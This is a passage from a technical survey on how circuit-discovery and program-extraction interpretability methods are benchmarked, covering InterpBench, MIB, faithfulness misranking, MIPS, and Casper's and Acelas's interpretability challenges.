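| Input to head | 0.2 | No | 1 | 2/3 |
| MLP to output | 0.1 | No | 1 | 1 |

The curve plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included, moving down the list. It has a height of 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and a height of 1 over the rest, so the area is

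(1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

A simpler way to get the same number is to pair each true edge with each false one and find the fraction of pairs in which the true edge scores higher. Only one of the nine pairs is in the wrong order (the head-to-output edge scores below the input-to-output edge), so the result is again 8/9. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

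When true edges are rare, a tool can have a high area under the ROC curve and still pick out a bad circuit. Suppose a network has 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, and a tool ranks all the true edges just below 50 of the false ones. The area is 0.95, but the tool's top 50 edges include none of the circuit.

### InterpBench's ranking of the methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on InterpBench's 16 main models. For each model, they calculated the area under the curve over edges, varying the threshold in ACDC or the penalty strength in subnetwork probing to produce the curve. Ordinary subnetwork probing selects only components, so they counted an edge as found if the method kept the components at both ends. This probably lowers its score, since two components can belong to a circuit without being directly connected.

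ACDC did best overall. The effect size below is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.71 as large and values below 0.56 as negligible.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
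| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The result for subnetwork probing shows why it helps to test tools on known circuits. In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, the two methods performed about equally well.

The smaller differences deserve less weight. Gupta and colleagues describe ACDC as significantly better than edgewise subnetwork probing, but the effect is tiny and the p-value is one of ten from the same set of comparisons. They also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the test found no significant difference, but with only sixteen networks, it could easily miss a real one. On the network that checks whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues could not explain why.

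Plain EAP was clearly the worst of the five. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because EAP uses gradients, or slopes, which are very small in these networks. The flat stretch in the earlier example shows how this could happen. When a network is almost certain of its answer, a small nudge barely changes its output, so an edge can matter a lot and still have a slope near zero. EAP-IG also measures slopes at points where the network is less certain, which may be why it did not have the same problem.

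This explanation is in tension with InterpBench's claim to be a worst-case analysis, which means that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in these networks will not give faithful results in the best language models. The claim is reasonable if a method fails because the task is too hard for it, since larger models are presumably harder. But EAP may have failed only because of the small gradients, which a language model need not have. The claim would be safer if it covered only failures that also occur in networks with ordinary gradients.

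### MIB

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on GPT-2 small and three larger language models, up to Llama 3.1 8B. The four main tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB uses a model for a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. It fixes in advance which other input supplies the replacement values, because this choice partly defines the task. Part of the test data is private, and researchers submit their results to a public leaderboard.

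MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, researchers submit a score for every edge or component, or a series of circuits of increasing size. In the causal variable localization track, they start with a hypothesis about the algorithm and submit the location where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. The benchmark performs interchange interventions at that location and usually reports how often the model's output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

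The circuit track starts from a standard formula for faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

N is the full network, C is the tool's circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The quantity m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer that would be right for the other input. If m is 5 for N, 1 for ∅ and 3 for C, then f = (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

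Faithfulness can also be greater than 1. Some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may favour that answer more strongly than the full network does. If m were 9 for the circuit in this example, f would be 2. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes, so they turn it into two scores. With k as the share of the network's edges in the circuit:

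CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk
CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the benchmark approximates them by measuring f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, increases with any departure from the full network's behaviour, so 0 is best.

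Suppose one method's circuits have f = 1 at every size, and another's have f = 2 over half the range and f = 1 over the rest. The first method gets a CPR of 1 and a perfect CMD of 0. The second gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, so it scores better on CPR but worse on CMD. CMD is the more relevant score for finding a network's true mechanism, because the mechanism includes any components that lower the network's performance.

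The best possible value of either score is unknown on a real language model, and testers can't use either one to determine whether a circuit is missing something. Mueller and colleagues therefore added one small network with a known IOI circuit, on which they report the area under the ROC curve.

### What MIB found

The version of EAP-IG that moves the network's input step by step from one example to the other did best on average on both CPR and CMD. Methods that select edges beat methods that select components, probably because MIB counts including a component as including all of its outgoing edges. Replacement values from another input worked better than averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB also uses values from another input to score the circuits.

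The results on the known circuit are less clear. The table below shows them alongside the results for IOI in GPT-2 small. The information flow method in the table uses no interventions and adds an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input.

| Method | Known circuit: ROC area | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
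| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, moving each layer's activity | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Information flow | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Exact edge patching has the best scores on GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the known circuit, with an area of 0.28. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, so the scores seem to contain information about the circuit but rank the edges in the wrong direction. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why exact patching sometimes does poorly. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

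Information flow ties with the overall winner on the known circuit but is far behind it on GPT-2 small. A good faithfulness score on a language model is therefore weak evidence that the same method would find a known circuit. The table doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading, because the two results come from different networks, and one known circuit is too few to support a firm conclusion. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, so a difference of a few hundredths is probably noise.

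MIB's results are also evidence against treating InterpBench as a worst-case test. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench, but in MIB its CMD for Llama was 0.01 on both IOI and arithmetic, which is close to perfect. It also scored slightly above the leading version of EAP-IG on MIB's network with a known circuit, although that network is an SIIT model too.

In the causal variable track, the alignment method DAS generally did best, as expected, since it is the only method in the comparison that learns its map from the hypothesised algorithm. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's neurons. For the variable that holds the answer to a multiple-choice question in Gemma 2, for example, the average score across layers was 95% for DAS, 84% for selected neurons and 73% for selected autoencoder features. The track assumes that the model has the variable, but Mueller and colleagues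 acknowledge that it may not.

### The leaderboard since then

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another noticed that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some samples and a negative one on others, so it dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This gave very good CMD scores in most settings, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions the CMD was worse than plain EAP's, at 0.45 against 0.09.

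Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. None of the new entries has a result for the known circuit, so we can't tell from the competition whether they got better at finding the right edges.

One team entered the variable track, and it let DAS learn with non-linear functions. This raised the average for Llama from 75% to 83% on questions about which continent a city is in. Since flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network, Arad and colleagues ask for further checks that the model really uses these features.

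Later work mostly improves the estimates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient step in EAP and EAP-IG with another way of passing importance backwards through the network, and reports that it also works well for edges on MIB. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for how the gradient changes. The corrected scores beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings, all except IOI in Gemma 2. The paper also checks which attention heads the correction finds, using exact patching as the ground truth. This is a sensible test of the approximation, but exact patching was a poor guide to the true edges on MIB's known circuit.

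In September 2026, MAttr led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). If this is the CPR average, as its size suggests, the circuits typically favoured the right answer several times as strongly as the full models do. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) argues that most of MAttr's lead on CPR comes from this kind of overshoot. On that paper's own tasks, MAttr had the highest CPR for faithfulness but the worst CMD. The paper promotes a rival method, which beat MAttr on CMD but trailed it on CPR on MIB's public test data. Even so, the objection follows from the formulas. Anyone using the CPR leaderboard to choose a tool for recovering mechanisms should look at CMD first.

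### Adding more checks

Faithfulness also depends on the kind of ablation. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing it can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Their library, CircuitKIT, puts 13 discovery methods behind one interface, although they have tested only six of them across several families of models. It runs six checks on each circuit:

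- Replace the signals outside the circuit with those from another input and measure faithfulness.
- Remove everything outside the circuit, using zeros or averages, and measure it again.
- Repeat the search on different samples and see how far the circuits overlap.
- Reword the inputs or change them in other ways, and see whether the score holds.
- Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size.
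- Try the circuit on a related task.

Comparing with random circuits is especially useful, because a faithfulness of 0.6 would mean little if random circuits of that size scored 0.5. But none of the six checks uses a known circuit, so a method that picked the same wrong edges every time would get a perfect overlap score.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

When Geng and colleagues tested faithfulness on the InterpBench networks, the circuit that was worse at reproducing the network's answers sometimes got the better faithfulness score. They ran the same test on trained language models. In both tests they compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would normally do better at both faithfulness and reproducing the answers.

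Their main faithfulness score compares probabilities. For a circuit S and a type of ablation a,

F_a(S) = −average over x of KL( p_M(x) ‖ p_{S,a}(x) )

where p_M(x) is the full network's distribution over possible outputs for input x, and p_{S,a}(x) is the circuit's. KL is the divergence between the two, so the best possible score is 0 and worse circuits have more negative scores.

Their measure of held-out behaviour, Q, compares answers:

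Q(S) = share of answers on new inputs for which S and the full network agree

They always measure Q by replacing everything outside the circuit with values from other inputs, whatever ablation they used for F. The network's mistakes count as answers to reproduce. (The exception is a task called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. There Q is the share of completions that are in fact later.) If B has the higher Q and W the lower, faithfulness *misranks* the pair when

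Q(B) > Q(W) but F_a(W) > F_a(B)

Besides the ten InterpBench networks, Geng and colleagues used four tasks with published circuits in trained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and completing acronyms. They ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and cut every result to the size of the reference circuit. They then compared circuits that the same method had found for the same task. The results for the four language-model tasks were:

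| Method | Pairs misranked, values from other inputs | Average loss in Q | Pairs misranked, averages | Pairs misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Even with the least disruptive ablation, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, and in 2.5% to 16.2% on the InterpBench networks. Changing the formula for F hardly helped. Two other common scores, based on differences in logits (the raw outputs that are converted into probabilities) and in probabilities, misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the language-model pairs.

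The losses in the third column are small, however. Geng and colleagues used 100 test inputs and three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per input, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of these circuits may have scored worse by chance. EAP-IG had the highest rate, but its circuits for IOI and Greater-Than nearly all agreed with the network or answered correctly, averaging 98% and 99.7%, so the choice between them matters little.

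F and Q can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the full network gives two answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, one circuit gives them 0.48 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first circuit has a different top answer from the network but almost the same probabilities (a divergence of 0.003). The second has the same top answer but a divergence of 0.47. Q ranks the second circuit higher, while F ranks the first higher, which is arguably the more reasonable ranking. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can disagree, and put more weight on how often they disagree by a lot.

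Some disagreements are very large. Another experiment used edited circuits instead of running a discovery method. Each was made by replacing between one edge and three quarters of the edges in a reference circuit with the same number of edges from outside it. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits when the replacement values came from other inputs. When the replacement values were zeros, it misranked 53.4%, about the rate expected by chance, and the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 points worse. Zeros are not always the worst choice. When each pair consisted of the published IOI circuit and an edited one, the misranking rate was 33.9% with averages and only 3.9% with zeros.

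### The restoration test

Geng and colleagues think the cause is what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit also changes the signals that the circuit's components receive. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work with these altered signals, even if it is worse at reproducing the network's normal behavior.

To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs in which the preferred circuit was at least half a point worse and the misranking also appeared on new inputs. They then restored some of the ablated signals, at the same places for both circuits, to their values in the intact network, without changing the circuits themselves. For each pair they tried up to 50 sets of places, restoring from 5% to 80% of the eligible groups of connections. They counted a success only if the same set of places also corrected the ranking on new inputs.

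This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the original replacement values came from other inputs. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, typically the signals into a single component. With fifty attempts per pair, some reversals could be due to luck, but the check on new inputs makes that less likely, so the result is good evidence that the altered signals contribute to these misrankings. Restoring signals does not provide a better score, however, because, as Geng and colleagues point out, a restored signal may give a circuit information that it could not have computed itself.

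They also acknowledge a deeper limitation of Q. It measures behaviour, so a circuit could reproduce every answer without containing the network's mechanism. Q also relies on ablation, which replaces values outside the circuit with values from other inputs. If altered signals can distort F, they can distort Q as well.

On nine of the ten InterpBench networks, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the network more often on average than the reference circuit did, and on the tenth both scored 100%. Judged by Q alone, the tool's circuits would beat the known circuit nearly every time. EAP-IG may still have found the right mechanism, because the expanded reference circuits include every outgoing edge of each component, and a tool could replace the useless ones with edges that help. But Q cannot distinguish such a circuit from one that gets the right answers by a different mechanism. A more direct test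 of whether faithfulness helps to recover a mechanism would have been to check, on these networks, whether circuits that score higher on faithfulness contain more of the known edges.

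## Counting a task as solved when an extracted program gives the right answers

A tool that returns a program seems easier to score than one that returns a list of edges, because the tester can run the program and needs no reference circuit. Michaud and colleagues used this approach to score MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), their automatic method for turning trained RNNs into Python code.

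### From a trained network to Python

MIPS first looks for the smallest RNN that can learn the task. It can vary the size of the memory, h, from 1 to 128 numbers, and the width and depth of the two small MLPs that update the memory (f) and compute the output from it (g). MIPS orders the roughly 75 million combinations by size, counting an extra layer as the biggest increase. It works upwards from near the small end, training five networks at each size it tries, until one gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples. Then it searches the smaller sizes for the smallest one that works.

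The weights of this network usually still look random, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs. Suppose f is linear:

new h = Wh + Vx + b

For any invertible matrix A, the network could store Ah instead of h. It would then need AWA⁻¹ in place of W, AV in place of V and Ab in place of b, and g would have to undo A, but every output would stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to simplify the network in five normalising steps:

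1. Whitening rescales the memory so that it varies equally in every direction. This makes the next step numerically stable.
2. The Jordan normal form brings W as close to diagonal as possible, so that the numbers in the memory affect one another as little as possible.
3. The Toeplitz step uses the freedom that remains to simplify V, which controls how the input enters the memory.
4. De-biasing removes any part of b that has no effect on later steps, and corrects g to match.
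5. Quantisation rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

The tasks involve only bits and whole numbers, so MIPS assumes that the network is a finite state machine, which moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. If so, the network's memory should take only certain values, each spread into a cluster by a little noise. MIPS can read these clusters in two ways.

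The *integer autoencoder* looks for a regular grid in the values a memory takes. Suppose a memory of one number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 or 5, and MIPS replaces the value with k. A similar method works for larger memories.

The *Boolean autoencoder* treats each cluster as a combination of bits. Four clusters, for example, can be matched to the four combinations of two bits in 24 ways. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

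At this point f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS uses *symbolic regression* to look for formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it can always list the cases in which the result is 1, but it uses a shorter formula based on the number of 1s if one fits. For whole numbers, it tries a linear formula and then searches through formulas of up to six symbols. It then puts the formulas into a Python loop.

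The best-known program that MIPS extracted adds two binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit. The network's memory formed four clusters, which MIPS read as an output bit and a carry bit. With s and t as the current digits, the rules are:

output = carry XOR s XOR t
new carry = 1 if carry + s + t > 1, otherwise 0

Adding 3 (1, 1, 0 with the lowest digit first) and 1 (1, 0, 0) goes as follows.

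| Step | s, t | Carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. Engineers call this a ripple-carry adder, and a programmer who knew only the task would probably write the same program. The four clusters are therefore the evidence that the network works this way, and the correct sums add very little.

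### Two programs for the same sum

Michaud and colleagues use two programs for Sum_Last5, the task of adding the last five numbers, to show what the normalising steps do. Here x is the newest number. Each update uses the old values of a to e, and the output uses the new ones.

| | Without normalising | With normalising |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a to e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
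| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

Both programs are correct, but read as code, they are different algorithms. The normalised one stores the last five numbers and adds them up at the end. In the other, d is always 483 minus the sum of the last five numbers, so the program stores the total and updates it, using the other four variables to calculate what to drop.

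The program without normalising is probably closer to the numbers in the trained network's memory, since MIPS changed the coordinates less to get it. But even this program doesn't use those numbers directly, because the integer autoencoder uses its own grid. The two programs' variables carry exactly the same information, because a linear map plus some constants converts one set into the other. A benchmark that allows linear maps would therefore have to accept both programs, while one that requires each variable to match a particular number in the memory might reject both.

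Neither program reproduces the network's raw outputs, which are not whole numbers. The reported loss for Sum_Last5 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13, so the network's answers must be rounded before they can count as correct.

Rounding matters even more for bitwise AND, where the output should be 1 only if both input bits are 1. The network that MIPS found for this task has no non-linear step, so it cannot compute AND exactly. The best it can do is

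output = (s + t)/2 − 1/4

This gives −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when there are zero, one or two 1s. Each answer is off by 1/4, the error implied by the reported loss, and rounds to the right bit. The network apparently just adds the two bits, and the logical operation comes from the rounding.

The program MIPS extracted from this network is very different. It has two Boolean variables, and the rule for one of them lists six cases. If the current bits differ, this variable records whether the previous two bits were both 0, which never affects any answer. Three possible sums would naturally give three clusters, so MIPS may have split one of them to get the four that two Boolean variables require. Nobody would write this program from the task description, which is good evidence that MIPS derives its programs from the network, but the program is still a poor explanation of a network that adds two bits.

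### The task list and the scores

Michaud and colleagues wrote the 62 tasks by hand and kept at most six from any group of very similar ones. A task counts as solved if and only if the method produces a Python program that performs it with 100% accuracy.

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, was given the same tasks. It received a list of ten inputs and a list of the matching outputs, but no network, and had to propose a formula and turn it into Python. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

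| Family | Tasks | Solved by MIPS | Solved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays of zero to five steps, including a bit shift | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Running sums: the last two to seven numbers, or all | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Parity of various sets of bits | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Detecting or counting patterns, such as palindromes or even numbers | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Adding two numbers in bases 2 to 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Running sums modulo 3 to 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
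| Absolute values and comparisons with the previous number | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Minimum, maximum and most frequent number | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Bitwise logic | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Simulating Newton's laws of motion | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Binary division by 3, 5 or 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Reducing a 4-bit image to 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **62** | **32** | **30** |

Both methods solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. Delays and running sums make up 14 of MIPS's 32 successes. (This includes two tasks not among the twelve near-identical ones counted earlier: returning the current number, which is a delay of zero, and summing all the numbers so far.)

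The journal version of the paper also lists which part of MIPS handles each task. MIPS solved 17 of the 18 tasks that need only linear formulas, 10 of the 15 that need Boolean formulas, and 5 of the 27 that need the more general search for integer formulas. Michaud and colleagues did not expect it to solve the other two tasks in the benchmark. Most of the 32 solved tasks therefore involve networks whose algorithm is linear or handles a few bits.

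The two totals are not a fair comparison of the methods. GPT-4 Turbo had ten positions from which to guess the rule, while each RNN trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples, about 41 million in total. Luck also seems to have affected GPT-4 Turbo's results, since it solved the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could solve some tasks that a language model could not, and they say the benchmark can never show that MIPS outperforms a language model.

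MIPS came close to solving some of the tasks it failed, but the pass criterion gives no credit for a nearly complete reading of a network. When the task was to subtract the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one, the lookup table had the wrong integer in a few places. Michaud and colleagues say a person could still recognise the formula, but the method needs a perfect table. MIPS failed on the most-frequent-number tasks because those networks stored information in continuous values and were not finite state machines.

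### Why a pass doesn't show recovery

Write T for the task, N for the network and P for the extracted program. Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their RNNs failed to learn perfectly, so for every tested input x,

N(x) = T(x)

It follows that, on those inputs, P(x) = T(x) exactly when P(x) = N(x), so a program that matches the task can't be told apart from one that matches the network. The criterion checks only the weakest level of agreement, which is the same outputs on test inputs. GPT-4 Turbo demonstrates this, as it passed 30 times without a network to read.

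Michaud and colleagues could fairly reply that they were testing program synthesis, which aims to produce working code, so correct answers are the right thing to measure. In the journal version, they say they wanted only to show that fully automatic extraction is possible. MIPS also gets its programs only from the network, because it fits each formula to a table taken from the network's memory.

This is a good defence of MIPS, but it relies on knowing how MIPS works, and a tool that ignored the network would get the same score. The criterion becomes a problem when someone uses it to compare other tools, especially those containing a language model that can recognise the task.

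The distinction also matters for the journal version's larger aim of ensuring that AI models implement their intended functions. The paper proposes turning a model into a program and then proving the program correct. Michaud and colleagues did this for the binary adder. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with an automated theorem prover, and proved that it correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers.

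The proof establishes that P(x) = T(x) for all 1,048,576 pairs, but it doesn't involve the network N. A single test batch covers at most a sixteenth of the pairs, so the network could be wrong on some pair outside it and the proof would still hold. Such an error is unlikely here because the reported loss on this task is zero, but nobody could assume the same of a larger network. The proof guarantees correct answers only for a user who replaces the network with the program. A tester could check every output of a network this small by running it on all the pairs, but showing that the network uses a carry bit would still require interventions on its memory.

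### Later methods

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from RNNs to transformers. They report results comparable to MIPS's on the discrete tasks the two methods share. Their method also handles tasks with continuous intermediate values, which MIPS could not.

The method works only on a special design, the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, each attention head learns to copy one earlier value, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. These choices gradually become all-or-nothing during training. The method then checks whether each head copies from a fixed number of steps back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, fits a formula to each MLP, and traces the calculation back from the output. This is a sensible way to build readable networks, but it doesn't show that the same steps would work on an ordinary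 transformer.

Zhang and colleagues' networks gave correct answers before their structure had become fully discrete, so accuracy alone would not show when the final mechanism was in place. The researchers could also steer the method towards different but equivalent programs by changing the architecture. All of those programs would meet the pass criterion, whichever network they came from.

Other recent methods compare the program with the network instead of the task, as Huang and colleagues do with their 90% threshold. But if the network is almost perfect, matching it is again nearly the same as solving the task. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a check on an intermediate step. Its programs predict which tokens an attention head will attend to, and they overlap with the real attention patterns by up to 99%. When the researchers replaced heads with programs, the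 programs with higher overlap worsened the model's text predictions less.

GPT-4 Turbo's score dates from January 2024. A newer model would probably guess more of the rules from the same lists, which would raise the score that a tool can get without access to a network. Giving the language model only the network's weights, as Ahmed did, prevents it from guessing from examples, but it could still guess from its knowledge of famous datasets.

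### Casper's challenges

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, set two public challenges for mechanistic interpretability researchers. For each, he invented a rule for labelling inputs and trained a network on the labels. Entrants had to recover the rule and explain how the network applied it. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that researchers usually choose which networks to study, and may choose ones that happen to be easy to interpret, so the challenges took that choice away.

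One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule compared each image with a particular picture of a "1", adding up the differences in brightness between matching pixels. Images with a very small or very large total got the label 1, and those in between got 0. Entrants received this picture as a hint.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn recovered the rule, as they describe in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges*. In a layer of 200 neurons they found 48 that detect images similar to the "1" and 31 that detect images similar to its negative, while the other 121 did nothing useful. Their version of the rule multiplies instead of subtracting. With x as the brightness of a pixel in the image and c as the brightness of the same pixel in the picture, they calculate

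score = Σ x(c − 1/2)

and label an image 0 if its score is in a middle range. This looks different from Casper's rule but is almost the same. If every c is exactly 0 or 1, then |x − c| = x + c − 2xc, so Casper's total is a constant minus twice this score. A grader who compared the two formulas as text could have marked a correct answer wrong.

The score-based rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested the mechanism by disabling each group of neurons in turn. Disabling the neurons that detect the negative reduced performance to chance on images similar to the negative, while disabling the other group had almost no effect on those images. The reverse was true for images similar to the "1".

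Casper reports that one person found the rule with the help of the hint, just by playing with the network and without any mechanistic interpretability. That person would have received full marks under a score based only on the rule.

### A correct explanation without the rule

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output 0 or 1. The correct output followed a rule that combined several inequalities, with square roots and a remainder. The network trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and got 98.6% of all pairs right.

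Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this rule. In their follow-up post of the same title, they argue that the network never learned it and had mostly memorised the shapes that the two classes form on a grid of all pairs. Their simplified account, with x and y as the two numbers, is that the network outputs 1 if

p(x) + q(y) > first threshold, and
r(x) + s(y) > second threshold

where p, q, r and s are memorised tables with one entry per number. They tested the part of the account that runs from these two sums to the output, by swapping in values from other inputs wherever it predicted that the swap would make no difference. About 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

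Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider the missing rule a failure, because they had worked out most of what the network does and doubted that the rule would help them predict its behaviour better. Casper agreed that the missing rule was no loss for interpretability in general, but warned that if networks often fill in the gaps between memorised examples instead of learning a program, researchers shouldn't expect to find programs inside them.

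Casper's rule agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs, while the four-table explanation, which treats attention as fixed, agrees with the full network on 91.5%. A benchmark that scored either recovery of the rule or agreement with the network's answers would therefore rank Casper's rule higher, even though the network probably doesn't use it.

The explanation may not be right either. *Thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* proposes a different one, in which the network uses the first number to choose a row of the grid and then colours parts of that row. Keeping only 4 of the MLP's 1,024 neurons reproduces 98.7% of the network's answers. The post also disputes that attention adds only noise. Replacing the attention patterns of all eight heads with their averages preserves 92.9% of the answers, but leaving two of the heads intact raises this to 98.9%.

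Casper found both accounts impressive and remarked on how different they were. The second has had less testing, and its author is not certain it is correct. The two may be partly compatible, since a network could colour rows in a regular way and still memorise where each colour ends. Knowing the labelling rule does not help choose between them, because the rule describes the training data, not the network's mechanism.

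### Capture-the-flag challenges

In cybersecurity, a capture-the-flag contest asks players to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof of success. Alejandro Acelas designed three similar challenges for interpretability. An online system scores each entry on a held-out test set, so no judge has to decide whether an explanation is good enough. The rules restrict how contestants may use the network, to make it harder to get the right answers without understanding it.

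- **Repairing a network.** A transformer with two layers checks whether a sequence is a palindrome, but Acelas has set the weights of one attention head to zero. Contestants must write new weights for it without using gradient descent.
- **Predicting longer inputs.** A transformer adds binary numbers on short inputs and does a different but related task on longer ones. Contestants may run it only on sequences of up to 9 tokens and must predict its outputs on sequences of 24.
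- **Finding hidden behaviour.** A transformer copies every other token of its input, except when the input fits one of five secret patterns. A pattern might be that every token is a multiple of three. Contestants must predict what the network does on several hundred inputs from each pattern.

The challenge with longer inputs avoids the main weakness of MIPS's criterion. A contestant who sees addition on the short inputs and writes an ordinary adder will get the long ones wrong, because the task changes when the inputs get longer. The hidden patterns are also hard to find by trial and error, because they cover less than 0.001% of possible inputs. A random batch of a thousand inputs has less than a 1% chance of containing one.

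These scores still depend only on the submitted answers, so they mean little if a contestant breaks the rules. Someone who ran the network on the long inputs could get a perfect score. Acelas therefore also forbids computing the long-input activations by multiplying the weight matrices by hand, which amounts to running the network. For the hidden patterns, Acelas admits that the rule against large-scale searching is hard to define and suggests a limit of about a thousand inputs per batch.

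Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at the longer-input and hidden-pattern challenges and thought they might be impossible with the tools of the time. Until someone solves them by examining the network's internals, a low score could mean either that a tool is poor or that the challenge is too hard for any tool.

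## Scoring explanations written by language model agents

Researchers now build *agents*, language models that choose and run their own experiments, and ask them to explain in plain English what each part of a network does. Unlike Acelas's challenges, these explanations need a judge to decide whether a sentence such as "this head averages the marks" is right. When there are hundreds of components, the judge is usually another language model.

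### Describing functions from the outside

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark of explanations written by agents, used over 2,000 generated functions instead of a network. The agent could run each function on any inputs it chose. Some functions do arithmetic, some change strings, and some respond to a concept such as road transport. Some also have exceptions. For example, one returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

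If the agent returned code, the researchers ran it and compared the results with the real function's. If it returned a description, a second language model used the description to pick which one of three examples came from the function. They repeated this with ten sets of examples per function. The weakest agents scored about a third, the same as guessing.

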